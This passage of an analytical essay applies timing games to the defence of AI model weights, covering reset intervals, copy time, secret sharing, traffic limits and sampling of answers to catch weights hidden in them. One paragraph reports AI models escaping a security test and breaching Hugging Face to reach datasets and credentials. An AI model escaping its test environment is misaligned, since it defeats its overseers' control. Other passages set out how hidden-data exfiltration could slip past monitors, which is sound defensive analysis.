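Parts of the argument are already in print. Merlevede and colleagues proved the nearest published version of the condition V < k1, but for a resource that the defender can win back. Wasil and colleagues pointed out, without using a game, that stolen weights can't be recalled. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues formalised the theft of weights as a security game, but they study how to check a model's responses so that an attacker can't smuggle the weights out inside them. A brief search found no earlier work that applies FlipIt to model weights or explains why FlipIt's results fail for them. Somebody may still have published the argument, since each step is short once the parts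 are together.

### Three objections

Developers keep replacing their models, which partly challenges the claim that no action by the defender can restore the earlier state. A developer that releases a better model is once again the only one with its best weights, so a thief who wanted the most advanced model available loses much of the gain. But unlike a stolen password that has since been changed, the old copy works as well as it did on the day of the theft. It may be all that the thief needs if the goal was a model without the developer's restrictions. The new weights can also be stolen as soon as they exist, so the developer has to protect them too.

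Copies also lose value with time, even if the developer does nothing, because competitors catch up and free models may eventually perform as well as the stolen one. This challenges the claim that one moment of access is enough. An attacker who wants a lasting income has to return for newer weights, so its gain depends again on how often it can get in. For any one theft, though, ageing only makes V smaller. It can deter a thief by bringing V below k1, even without resets, but in the running example the loss would have to be fast. A copy that at first earned as much as control of the machine would have to lose half its value about every three weeks for V to fall to the equivalent of 30 days.

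Of the three objections, the one that copying takes time best supports regular resets. It also challenges the claim that one moment is enough, but it concerns the time before the copy is complete. A large model's weights are big files, and an attacker who sends them out too quickly may attract attention. The survey *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) describes this trade-off in Durkota and colleagues' 2017 model of data theft. A small flow of data is hard to detect, but the information arrives later and is worth less to the attacker. In that model, the defender does best to vary its detection threshold at random, which reduces the amount stolen by 30 percent compared with a fixed threshold.

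The delay may be shrinking. Brown and colleagues estimate that compressing the weights could cut the time needed to send them out from months to days. Copying would still take time, however, and they assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than all of it. If a reset interrupts the copying and the thief has to start again, the interval between resets affects the chance of success, p, and therefore whether the attacker decides to break in at all. The reset has to come before the copy is complete, because a later reset can remove the intruder but not the copy.

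## When regular resets can still stop a theft

Copying a set of weights out of the developer's systems takes hours or days, and the thief needs access to those systems throughout. The theft therefore succeeds only if the copy finishes before the next reset.

### The chance that a foothold lasts long enough

Let T be the copying time, the time an attacker must hold a foothold to take a complete copy of the weights. Assume for now that every reset removes all footholds and that an interrupted attacker must start over. The model built on these assumptions, its formulas and all figures calculated from them are illustrations and don't come from a published source.

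Suppose the defender resets at equal intervals of δ0, and a foothold begins at a random moment. The time left until the next reset is then equally likely to be anything between zero and δ0. The thief fails if less than T remains, which happens in a fraction T/δ0 of cases. The chance that a foothold lasts long enough is therefore

1 − T/δ0

If δ0 is at most T, no foothold lasts long enough and the chance is zero. If attackers gain ν footholds a year, the number of completed thefts per year is

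ν × (1 − T/δ0)

A thief who can send out 10 megabytes a second needs 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to copy a model whose weights take up one terabyte. With weekly resets, 83 percent of footholds last long enough to finish the copy, but with daily resets none do.

The 60-day schedule from the running example would stop only 2 percent of thefts. If attackers gained four footholds a year, the first theft would come after an average of three months without resets and about three and a half months with weekly resets. Each reset prevents an average of ν × T thefts, because that is how many copies are in progress when it happens. In this example, it takes about 79 resets to prevent one theft. That number stays the same until the interval between resets shrinks to T, when thefts stop.

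Some published games are similar to this model. Farhang and Grossklags, who measured how long intruders go unnoticed, also built a game based on how long a system's protection holds, how long detection takes and how long the defender needs to react. A scheduled reset needs neither detection nor reaction, so it can interrupt a theft nobody has noticed.

In the general form of Anwar and colleagues' game about moving virtual machines, the attacker's gain can be any function of time that never decreases. This includes a gain that jumps from zero to V, the value of a complete copy, after time T. However, their proof that an equilibrium exists requires a gain without jumps, so it doesn't cover this case.

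### Why regular timing works better here

Random resets protected the defender in FlipIt against an attacker who could see when the last reset took place. They do less for a defender who is trying to interrupt a copy. If resets come at completely random times with an average gap of δ0, the chance that the next one is more than T away is

e^(−T/δ0)

This is always higher than 1 − T/δ0, and it never reaches zero, because a random schedule sometimes leaves a long gap. It is the same for every attacker, whether or not they can see the resets. The table shows the share of footholds that last long enough for a complete copy of the one-terabyte model under each kind of schedule.

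| Average time between resets | Regular resets, attacker enters at a random moment | Regular resets, attacker enters just after one | Random resets, any attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96% | 100% | 96% |
| 7 days | 83% | 100% | 85% |
| 2 days | 42% | 100% | 56% |
| 1 day | 0% | 0% | 31% |

In FlipIt, the defender had to reset twice as often to keep out an attacker who could see the resets. Here the safe interval is T whether or not the attacker can see them, because even a thief who enters the moment a reset ends doesn't have time to finish if the next reset comes sooner than T.

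For any average reset rate, equally spaced resets are the best defense against attackers who enter at random moments. If copying the weights takes time T, a gap of length g between resets gives thieves g − T in which to start a successful copy, or no time if g is shorter than T. If the defender lengthens one gap and shortens another, any added length beyond T gives thieves that much more time, but shortening a gap that was already below T doesn't reduce their time.

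Random timing still helps if the developer can't reset more often than once every T. An attacker who enters just after a reset always succeeds against a weekly schedule, but only 85 percent of the time if the resets are random.

The benefit of regular resets depends heavily on the interval being shorter than T, so the developer needs a safety margin. If the thief can send 12 megabytes a second instead of 10, copying the weights takes about 23 hours. Daily resets then stop 96 percent of thieves who enter at random moments, but none of those who enter just after a reset. Sending different parts of the weights from several machines at once also reduces the time needed, and Brown and colleagues found that compression can reduce it considerably.

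Resets can in principle be very frequent. Bangalore and Sood (2009) proposed Self-Cleansing Intrusion Tolerance, which regularly replaces web servers with clean virtual ones, whether or not anyone has detected an intruder. They wanted to cut each server's exposure from several months to less than a minute. A machine that has to load a terabyte of weights after each reset would take longer than a web server to come back online.

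### How often to reset to deter a thief

A developer doesn't have to make theft impossible if it can make it unprofitable. An intrusion costs the attacker k1 and brings V only if the foothold lasts long enough. An attacker who enters at a random moment therefore stays away if

V × (1 − T/δ0) < k1

For a copy worth more than the intrusion costs, this means that the defender has to reset at intervals shorter than

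T/(1 − k1/V)

With random resets, the average gap between resets has to be shorter than T/ln(V/k1). The table applies both limits to the one-terabyte model, using the running example's intrusion cost of 300,000 dollars. It leaves out the value to the attacker of controlling the machine. Including that value would make the limits slightly shorter.

| Value of a copy to the attacker | Regular resets that deter | Random resets that deter |
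|---|---|---|
| $300,000 or less | none needed | none needed |
| $400,000 | every 111 hours | every 97 hours on average |
| $780,000 | every 45 hours | every 29 hours on average |
| $3 million | every 31 hours | every 12 hours on average |
| $78 million | every 27.9 hours | every 5 hours on average |

If a copy is worth only a little more than an intrusion costs, the defender can let some footholds last long enough for a copy to finish, because a thief who expects to fail most of the time won't recover the cost. If a copy is very valuable, even a small chance of success attracts the thief, so the limit on the time between resets approaches T, though it never falls below T however valuable the weights are. In the model with instantaneous copying, no schedule could deter such a thief.

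An attacker who can time its entry to follow a reset doesn't face this uncertainty. If the interval between resets is longer than T, the attacker succeeds every time, so the defender has to reset at least once every 28 hours against any attacker for whom a copy is worth more than the intrusion costs.

### If partial copies add up, or a reset misses the intruder

A thief might not have to start again after an interruption, because the part of the file already copied out of the network is on the thief's own disk. If the weights haven't changed, the thief can use the next foothold to fetch the rest, so resets only delay the theft.

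With daily resets, a foothold that begins at a random moment lasts 12 hours on average. The one-terabyte copy takes about 28 hours, so the thief needs about three footholds. At four footholds a year, that is about nine months, compared with three months if there were no resets. When the interval is no longer than T, the average number of footholds needed is approximately

2 × T/δ0 + 2/3

Hourly resets would raise the number of footholds needed to about 56, and the theft would take 14 years. With daily resets, an attacker who enters just after each reset would need only two footholds. Very frequent resets can therefore protect the weights for a long time, but only if new footholds are hard to gain.

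Resets are less useful if they sometimes fail to remove the intruder. Suppose each reset has a 90 percent chance of removing an intruder, independently of the others. With daily resets, about 9 percent of footholds would last long enough for the one-terabyte copy. With hourly resets, the intruder would have to survive about 28 resets in a row, which is practically impossible.

However, malicious software that survives one reset will usually survive the next. It may sit in a part of the machine that the reset doesn't touch, or in the stored image from which the developer rebuilds the system. It can then keep copying the weights through every reset, so no reset schedule will stop the theft.

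### Shares that expire

A developer can change the stored data at each reset so that a thief can't combine pieces copied before the reset with pieces copied after it. *Proactive secret sharing*, a method from cryptography, does this without changing the secret itself.

The idea comes from *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991), which studies an intruder that moves through a network. The intruder controls only a limited fraction of the machines at any moment, but over time it may control all of them. The paper proves that the network can still keep a secret if the machines regularly exchange messages to renew what they store. A machine reboots from read-only memory once its infection is detected.

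According to Ostrovsky and Yung, such protection is possible only if machines can erase parts of their memory, since the intruder could otherwise collect the old pieces later. A machine also needs fresh random numbers after rebooting, because the intruder may have read the old ones.

In 1995, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues developed a more practical scheme in *Proactive Secret Sharing*. It builds on ordinary secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares so that a certain number of them reveal it and any smaller number reveal nothing about it. The following invented example has three servers, any two of which can recover the secret. All numbers wrap around at 11, so 11 counts as 0 and 12 counts as 1.

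1. **Splitting the secret.** The secret is 5. The owner picks a random straight line that has the value 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x. Each server receives the line's value at its own number, so servers 1, 2 and 3 hold 8, 0 and 3. Two points fix a line, so any two servers can work out the value at x = 0. One share alone fits every possible secret equally well.
2. **Exchanging random numbers.** At the start of the next period, each server picks a random line that has the value 0 at x = 0. Suppose these lines are 2x, 7x and 4x. Each server privately sends the others the values of its line at their numbers.
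3. **Renewing the shares.** Each server adds the values it received, and its own, to its old share. The three lines add up to 13x, which is the same as 2x, so the shares now lie on the line 5 + 5x. The servers hold 10, 4 and 9, and the secret is still 5.
4. **Erasing the old shares.** Each server deletes its old share and the random values used to renew it.

Suppose a thief took the 8 from server 1 before the renewal and the 4 from server 2 after it. The line through these two points has the value 1 at x = 0, which is not the secret. The two shares still fit every possible secret. To learn the real one, the thief has to take two shares from the same period.

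Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last for five years. Weekly renewal cuts the time an attacker has to break into enough servers from five years to one week, after which the attacker has to start again. Renewal also restores the assumption behind *FlipThem*'s AND rule that an attacker must control all the resources at the same time. Without renewal, a thief could copy the shares one by one and keep them.

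The full scheme also protects against servers that cheat. Each server can check the values it receives, and the honest servers exclude any that send false ones. They can also rebuild a server's lost or damaged share without revealing it to anyone else. These protections work only if the intruder controls fewer than half of the servers in each period. A server that the intruder controls during a renewal counts as compromised in both the period before and the period after.

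Herzberg and colleagues assume that a reboot or similar measure can remove a detected intruder. An implant that survived such measures on enough servers would defeat this scheme too, because it could read the new shares as soon as the servers computed them.

The method is feasible for stored weights. Each share is as large as the secret, so five servers would need five terabytes to hold shares of a one-terabyte model. The servers would send each other a total of 20 terabytes at each renewal. A data centre can handle that, particularly if the model is only an archive or a backup.

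Protecting weights in use this way is much harder, because a machine normally needs the actual weights to run the model. If the servers combine their shares, the complete file is again on one machine, where an intruder can copy it. Ostrovsky and Yung showed that machines can compute with shares without assembling the secret. But this requires a great deal of communication, which Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues tried to reduce in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited*. Large language models use billions of weights to produce each word, so computing with shares would probably be far too slow for them.

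### Keys that the developer destroys

A simpler way to protect stored weights is to encrypt them and keep the key somewhere else. At each reset, the developer encrypts the weights again with a new key and destroys the old one. As with shares, a thief needs the encrypted file and its key from the same period, so a thief who has copied the file must steal the key before the developer destroys it.

Suppose a thief breaks into the file store once and the key store once, on unrelated days of the same year. If the developer replaces the key every week, the stolen key opens the stolen file only if both break-ins fall in the same week, which has a 1 in 52 chance. If the key never changes, the stolen key opens the file no matter when each was taken. The developer has to encrypt the whole file again with each new key. If it changes only the password that protects the key, the old key still opens the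 stolen file.

A thief who steals each week's key can still assemble a complete copy by taking half of the file one week and the other half the next. Renewed shares don't have this weakness, because shares from different periods can't be combined to recover the file.

Keys are also so small that an intruder who reaches one can copy it almost instantly, before any reset can happen. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who copies encrypted weights from a backup service and then needs only the key from the main server. They recommend keeping such keys in protective hardware, restricting who can restore a backup and replacing the keys when a model moves from training to serving users. The developer could also split the key into shares and renew them regularly, which takes far less storage and communication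 than doing the same with the weights.

Like secret sharing, encryption protects weights in storage better than weights in use. The machines that run the model have to decrypt the weights first, and an intruder who controls one of these machines may be able to copy the decrypted weights. To protect weights on these machines, the developer has to rely mainly on slowing down the copying.

### Limits on outbound traffic

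The chance that a foothold lasts long enough depends only on the ratio of T to the reset interval. Making the copy ten times slower therefore has the same effect as resetting ten times as often. If the thief could send only 1 megabyte a second, copying the one-terabyte model would take 11.6 days, and weekly resets would stop it.

In May 2025, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* reported that Anthropic had introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. With these limits, the large size of the weights helps the defender, because unusually heavy traffic can reveal a theft in progress and security systems can then block it. Anthropic expects to eventually set the limits so low that even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected.

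Anthropic lists these limits among more than 100 security controls, which also require two people to authorise access to the weights. The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. The announcement gives no rates or file sizes, so outsiders can't calculate T from it or judge whether the limits are low enough.

A developer can't cut off all outbound traffic while serving customers. According to Rinberg and colleagues, providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes flow in and out of their data centres every day. An intruder who controls the machines that run the model could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers to users, for an accomplice to collect. The hidden data would leave the network as ordinary text, so a limit on total traffic volume might not reveal it.

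### Checking the model's answers

Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to find such hidden data. A language model produces text in small pieces called *tokens*, choosing each one at random according to probabilities it calculates. A starting number called a *seed* determines the random choices, so someone with the same model, prompt and seed can run the model again and get almost the same answer. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, and comparing the two versions reveals the changes.

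The system works in three steps:

1. A server between the model and its users logs every prompt and answer, with the seed and the version of the model.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of these records at random and checks them against a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team investigates answers that differ too much from what the trusted copy would have produced.

Honest answers can also differ slightly from one run to the next, because computers may round numbers differently. In the experiments, this left more than one plausible choice for about 2 percent of tokens. The verification server therefore estimates the probability that the model honestly produced each token. An intruder can still hide data by choosing between tokens that the server accepts, but the number of such tokens limits how much data can get through.

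Checking answers takes much less computing power than producing them. The verification server can process a finished answer in a single pass instead of generating it token by token, and it only has to check a sample. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100 such answers. A provider that sends a terabyte of text a day, at an average of two kilobytes per message, would send about 500 million messages, so even the larger sample is a tiny fraction of the traffic.

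Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models with between 3 and 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, they calculated that an intruder could use less than 0.5 percent of the answers' capacity for hidden data without being detected, which would make the theft at least 200 times slower. Stealing a one-terabyte model with about a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

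The paper is inconsistent about the false alarm rate for the largest model, giving it as less than 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. With hundreds of millions of answers a day, this difference would greatly affect how many false alarms people have to investigate.

The 200-day figure also depends on the verification server and logs being secure, and on the intruder being unable to predict which answers the server will check or to influence the seeds. The verification server is itself a target because it holds a copy of the model, but it needs to send out so little data that the developer can severely restrict its traffic. The experiments don't cover *speculative decoding*, a common technique in which a smaller model drafts text for a larger one to check. An attacker might also find prompts that leave more tokens open to choice than the ones tested.

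If the estimate holds, even infrequent resets become useful again. At 200 days per copy, the 60-day schedule from the running example would interrupt every theft through the model's answers, as long as the thief had to start again after each reset. If the thief could combine partial copies, a full copy would take about seven footholds, or nearly two years at four footholds a year.

Slowing the copy and resetting regularly strengthen each other, because a thief who sends the weights out slowly enough to go unnoticed needs a foothold that lasts much longer. Rinberg and colleagues add that a theft spread over months or years may produce a model that is no longer valuable. They also warn of leaks too fast for anyone to react to, for example if an attacker took over 10,000 servers and sent a small part of the weights from each. A scheduled reset would probably also come too late.

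Traffic limits and checks on answers don't help if the weights can leave another way. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on protecting AI systems from the most capable states, said in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A thief who takes such a laptop doesn't need to send anything through the developer's network. Thiergart also said that the secret methods behind a model can be harder to protect than its weights, because they may fit into a couple of lines of code. Copying those takes seconds, so no reset schedule can interrupt the theft.

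## Stolen copies that age and models that are replaced

A copy that leaves the developer's systems before the next reset is permanent, but it can lose value as newer models appear. The faster it loses value, the more stealing weights resembles taking control in FlipIt, because the thief has to keep stealing newer models.

### Two kinds of value

How much value a stolen copy loses with age depends on what the thief wants. Its *competitive value* is its advantage over whatever else the thief could use, such as a free model or one the thief could train, and this falls as better models appear. Its *capacity for harm* is what the thief can do to other people with it, such as breaking into their computers. This depends on how well those people can defend themselves, and a better model elsewhere doesn't make an old one worse at finding a flaw in a hospital's server.

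A company that steals weights to catch up with a rival cares about their competitive value, a terrorist group cares about their capacity for harm, and a government may care about both.

### How quickly better models appear

The best evidence on competitive value comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it used the index to compare the leading closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each day since the start of the year, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. Open models were four months behind on average, or six if the open model had to score higher outright. An earlier edition, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

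The average difference in score was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Someone who steals the best closed model on the day of its release can therefore expect to have it for roughly four to seven months before anyone can download an equally capable one.

The real gap may be wider because, as Epoch AI points out, open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may not be real, because testers often run open models through outside providers, which may not run them at full quality.

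Rival developers catch up with each other faster. Epoch AI also measured how long each model kept the highest score. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, held the lead for a median of about seven weeks and at most 98 days. Some lost it by statistically insignificant margins, so these figures somewhat exaggerate the pace. Chinese developers would gain more time from a theft because their models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI.

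In newer hacking tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. Earlier open models had been six to ten months behind. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months. The gap has widened slightly on the general index but narrowed on AISI's hacking tests, so the record is too mixed to project forward.

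### What an old copy can still do

According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If a stolen copy of one of those models, run without the safeguards, could help a novice in 2025, it could still do so in 2030 unless something else changed, such as stricter checks on who can order the materials.

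Defences against hacking can improve much faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. This was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic's partners had used it to find and fix flaws before its public release. A stolen copy can't exploit a flaw on a machine whose owner has installed the fix.

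However, a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In another October 2026 study, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An old model that can't find new flaws may still be able to exploit those that others find.

GLM-5.3 is free to download, so nobody has to steal it. Once an open model can do the same damage as a stolen one, the stolen copy is as dangerous as before but adds little to what criminals could already do. The main harm from the theft is that defenders lose warning time. AISI argues that a shorter gap between closed and open models leaves them less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A theft on release day leaves them no time, at least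 against that thief. If nobody ever releases an equally dangerous open model, the theft keeps adding to the danger for as long as the copy exists.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose that a copy's competitive value halves every four months. This rate is an assumption, since Epoch AI measures test scores and not what a model is worth, and all the calculations in this section are illustrations. A copy that the thief obtains t months after the model's release then has

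2^(−t/4)

of its original value. The table also shows a slower decline, in which the value halves every seven months.

| Theft comes after | Value left, halving every 4 months | Value left, halving every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% | 82% |
| 4 months | 50% | 67% |
| 6 months | 35% | 55% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 9% |

At the faster rate, a theft delayed by a year yields one-eighth as much. Slowing a theft has the same effect as postponing it. A thief who needed 200 days to smuggle the weights out in the model's answers would get a copy worth about a third of what the weights were worth at the start.

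Delay can also deter an attacker who wants only the copy, because they stay out once its value V is less than the cost of an intrusion, which is 300,000 dollars in the running example. A copy worth 780,000 dollars on release day falls below that after five and a half months, and one worth 78 million dollars after 32 months. Each doubling of the initial value adds only four months to the delay the developer needs.

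None of this applies to a thief who wants the ability to cause harm. The value of delaying that thief by a year depends entirely on what defenders do in that time.

### Theft across successive models

A developer that keeps replacing its models has a series of secrets to protect, each of which matters most while its model is current. Let h be the number of completed thefts per year, and let G be the time for which a model stays current. If thefts happen at random moments, the chance that thieves take a given model during that time is

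1 − e^(−h × G)

Two months is a reasonable value for G, based on release dates in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 through four releases of its main model, an average of 65 days apart. Anthropic's releases from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were an average of 62 days apart.

In the example of the one-terabyte model, copying takes about 28 hours and the attacker gains four new footholds a year. With resets every two days, about 42 percent of footholds last long enough to copy the model, so h is 1.67 a year. The chance that a given model is stolen while it is current is then about 24 percent.

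| Developer resets | Completed thefts per year | Chance of losing a given model while it is current | Chance of losing at least one model in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 4 | 49% | 98% |
| every week | 3.3 | 43% | 96% |
| every 2 days | 1.67 | 24% | 81% |
| every day | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns correspond to the two kinds of value. A competitor who wants to keep up has to keep stealing new models, but a thief who wants a dangerous model may need only one. With resets every two days, somebody will probably steal one within a year.

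Faster replacement makes each model safer without reducing the number of thefts. If the developer released a new model every month instead of every two months, the chance that a given model is stolen would fall to 13 percent, but there would be twice as many models to steal. The weights can also be stolen before release. If they sit on the developer's systems for two months beforehand, and releases are two months apart, each model is exposed for four months before its successor's release, and the chance that it is stolen rises to 43 percent.

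As far as competitive value is concerned, releasing a new model works like a defender's move in FlipIt. The share of time for which the developer is the sole owner of its best weights is

(1 − e^(−h × G))/(h × G)

or 87 percent with the figures above. FlipIt has the same formula for a player who moves at equal intervals against an opponent who moves at random. But the move cost in this version is the price of developing a new model, and no developer would pay that just to make a stolen copy obsolete.

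### A foothold that lasts through several releases

The calculation so far treats each theft as a separate event, but an intruder who stays in the network can take every new model as it arrives. Farhang and Grossklags studied a breach at Nortel, a telecommunications company, that began in 2000. Nortel took four years to discover it, and the database lists the time to containment as ten years. If a new model arrived every two months, an intruder who stayed for four years would collect about 24.

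Resets are useful against such an intruder even if they come too late to stop the first copy, because they protect models that the developer hasn't trained yet. Suppose that copying is quick compared with the time between resets, that the intruder arrives at a random moment, and that the next reset removes it. The intruder takes the current model and every model that appears during its stay. On average, that makes

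1 + δ0/(2 × G)

models per foothold, where δ0 is the interval between resets.

| Developer resets every | Models stolen per foothold |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 7 |
| 1 year | 4 |
| 6 months | 2.5 |
| 2 months | 1.5 |
| 1 month | 1.25 |
| 1 week | 1.06 |

The 1 in the formula stands for the model that was already there when the intruder arrived, which resets this infrequent can't save. The rest is proportional to the intruder's time in control, as in FlipIt, so more frequent resets reduce it. Most of the benefit comes from the first few resets a year. Going from yearly resets to one every two months saves 2.5 models per foothold, while going from monthly to weekly saves about 0.2. A reset just before each new model arrives would save every model after the first, provided it removed the intruder.

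Resets can now influence the decision to break in as well. If each new model is worth V to the thief, the attacker stays out when

V × (1 + δ0/(2 × G)) < k1

If an intrusion costs $300,000 and each copy is worth $150,000, the developer has to reset more often than every four months to deter the thief. If each copy is worth $250,000, the limit is about 24 days. If each copy is worth $300,000 or more, the first one pays for the intrusion, and no schedule at this pace deters the thief.

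### Timing games with discounting

If a stolen copy loses a constant percentage of its value each month, the thief's gains shrink as they would under exponential discounting, which Merlevede and colleagues added to FlipIt. A player's score in their game is the present value of its income minus the present value of its costs, scaled so that permanent control from the start is worth 1.

If both sides move at completely random times, the attacker's share of the total value is

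α1/(α0 + α1 + r)

where α0 and α1 are the two sides' move rates and r is the discount rate. Without discounting, r is zero and the share depends only on how often the two sides move. With discounting, some of the value is gone before the attacker's first move, and the defender, who starts in control, has already had it. The table applies the formula to an attacker who breaks in every 900 days on average.

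| How fast value falls | Attacker's share if the defender resets every 60 days on average | Attacker's share if the defender never resets |
|---|---|---|
| not at all | 6.3% | 100% |
| 10% a year | 6.2% | 80% |
| by half every four months | 4.7% | 16% |

The right-hand column also applies to a permanent copy that earns as much as control does. Discounting therefore makes the date of the theft matter, which it doesn't under FlipIt's long-run averages. In the discounted game, a defender who starts resetting can bring the attacker's share down towards the middle column. A developer can't reduce the share this way once the weights are outside, because discounting doesn't make it possible to take them back.

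Ageing also differs from discounting because it shrinks only the gain from a later intrusion, while discounting shrinks the cost as well. A thief interested in competitive value has to act early or not at all, so it can be enough for the defender to hold out for a few months.

Discounting also changes how often each side moves. The cost of a move comes immediately and the benefit comes later, so discounting makes each move less worthwhile. Merlevede and colleagues find that this always makes the defender reset less often. The attacker has the same reason to move less, but also a reason to hurry while the resource is still valuable. A more impatient attacker may therefore break in more often if the defender rarely resets, but it breaks in less often if the defender resets frequently.

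Equal intervals are also no longer guaranteed to be the best renewal schedule. An attacker who moves at equal intervals still does better than one who moves at completely random times at the same average rate, at least against a defender who moves at completely random times. But part of this advantage comes from the first move, which is the only one that matters to a thief who needs just one copy. On average, a periodic attacker makes that move after half an interval and a random attacker makes it after a whole one.

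Without discounting, the game has exactly one equilibrium when both sides move periodically and exactly one when both move at random. With discounting, it can have as many as three, and when there are several, the defender never resets in at least one of them. Merlevede and colleagues give an example with random moves in which the defender is far more impatient than the attacker. If their time unit is five months, as in the table, the defender's valuation halves about every four months, while the attacker's falls by only about 1 percent a year.

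| Defender resets, on average | Attacker breaks in, on average | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | every 65 months | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| every 141 months | every 26 months | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| every 21 months | every 15 months | 0.73 | 0.33 |

Both sides do best if the defender never resets. The defender collects most of the value before the first intrusion, and the attacker gets what comes later, which the defender hardly cares about. Never resetting is also the best equilibrium for both sides in the paper's example with periodic moves, where the paper's formula gives the defender a benefit of 0.94. The example appears to show the opposite because the paper's table lists that benefit as zero.

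A developer that cares only about its competitive lead resembles this impatient defender, and a thief who wants a model's capacity for harm resembles the patient attacker. By the time of the theft, the developer may have little left to lose, and so little reason to keep making resets that protect older models. The people the thief could harm with the copy aren't players in the game, and neither side's benefit includes their losses.

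## What an AI developer should resecure, and how often

An AI developer has to protect more than its weights, and regular resets suit several of its other assets better. The table sorts the developer's assets by what a reset restores. The sorting and all the calculations in this section are illustrations and don't come from a published source.

| Asset | What a reset restores | What the intruder keeps | What should set the schedule |
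|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords, keys and servers | Sole control | Files copied before the reset | The attacker's cost per intrusion |
| Computing power that runs models | Sole use | Earnings up to the reset | The attacker's cost per intrusion |
| Training systems | Control of future training | Tampering already trained into the model | The cost of repeating training |
| Model weights | Nothing, once a copy is complete | The copy | The copying time |
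| Research secrets | Nothing | The knowledge | No schedule works |

### Credentials, servers and computing power

A stolen password or key is useful only while it works, so FlipIt's rule applies and the developer should reset passwords and keys often enough that an intrusion costs the attacker more than it earns. In the running example, that means resetting them more than once every 60 days, or more than once every 30 days if the attacker can see when resets happen.

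Computing power fits the game just as well, because a thief who runs AI models on somebody else's account keeps earning money until the access ends. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes Jet Night, a service that sells access to leading models for about $60 a month. Google's researchers think it can make a profit only by using stolen keys. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys.

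Regular resets alone would not limit these losses enough, so a company also needs a spending limit on each key. One of Jet Night's suppliers used a victim's keys for more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly a million dollars. Even if a company replaced its keys every day, a thief who stole a key at a random moment could use it for 12 hours on average. With a limit of $1,000 an hour, those 12 hours would cost the company at most $12,000.

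Resets also have to be thorough. Some of the thieves created extra accounts to keep their access, including one disguised as an internal billing tool, and replacing the stolen key would not have closed these. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a November 2026 attack on routers and remote-control devices made by GL.iNet. A company that manages such equipment found an older backdoor, unrelated to the attack, on 49 of its routers, which somebody had been installing in batches since September 2025. It also found that an upgrade that kept a device's settings had kept its password file and login keys. Rebuilding a machine from a clean image is therefore safer than updating it.

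In July 2026, Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and datasets, rebuilt machines that OpenAI's models had compromised after escaping from a security test. Rebuilding them contained the intrusion, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026). But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the models had already accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Rebuilding a machine doesn't cancel stolen credentials, so they have to be replaced separately.

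### Training systems

An intruder who controls a training system can tamper with what the model learns. Resetting the system stops further tampering, but the model keeps what it has already learned. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), a legal commentary, warns that tampering with training data may begin weeks or months before anyone notices the model behaving oddly.

Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. If they know when an intruder arrived, they can return to a checkpoint from before the intrusion and repeat the training from there. Regular resets help to narrow down the time of arrival. If every reset removes any intruder and includes an inspection that would find one, then an intruder found today must have arrived since the last reset, and the developer has to repeat only the training done since then.

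The best interval therefore depends on what training costs. Suppose that a day of training costs 1 million dollars, a reset costs 20,000 dollars, and there are two intrusions a year, each of which forces the developer to repeat everything since the previous reset. With δ0 days between resets, the yearly cost in dollars is

365 × 20,000/δ0 + 2 × 1,000,000 × δ0

The total yearly cost is lowest, at 7.6 million dollars, when the developer resets about every two days. It would rise to 15 million with weekly resets and to 120 million with resets every 60 days, nearly all of it for repeated training.

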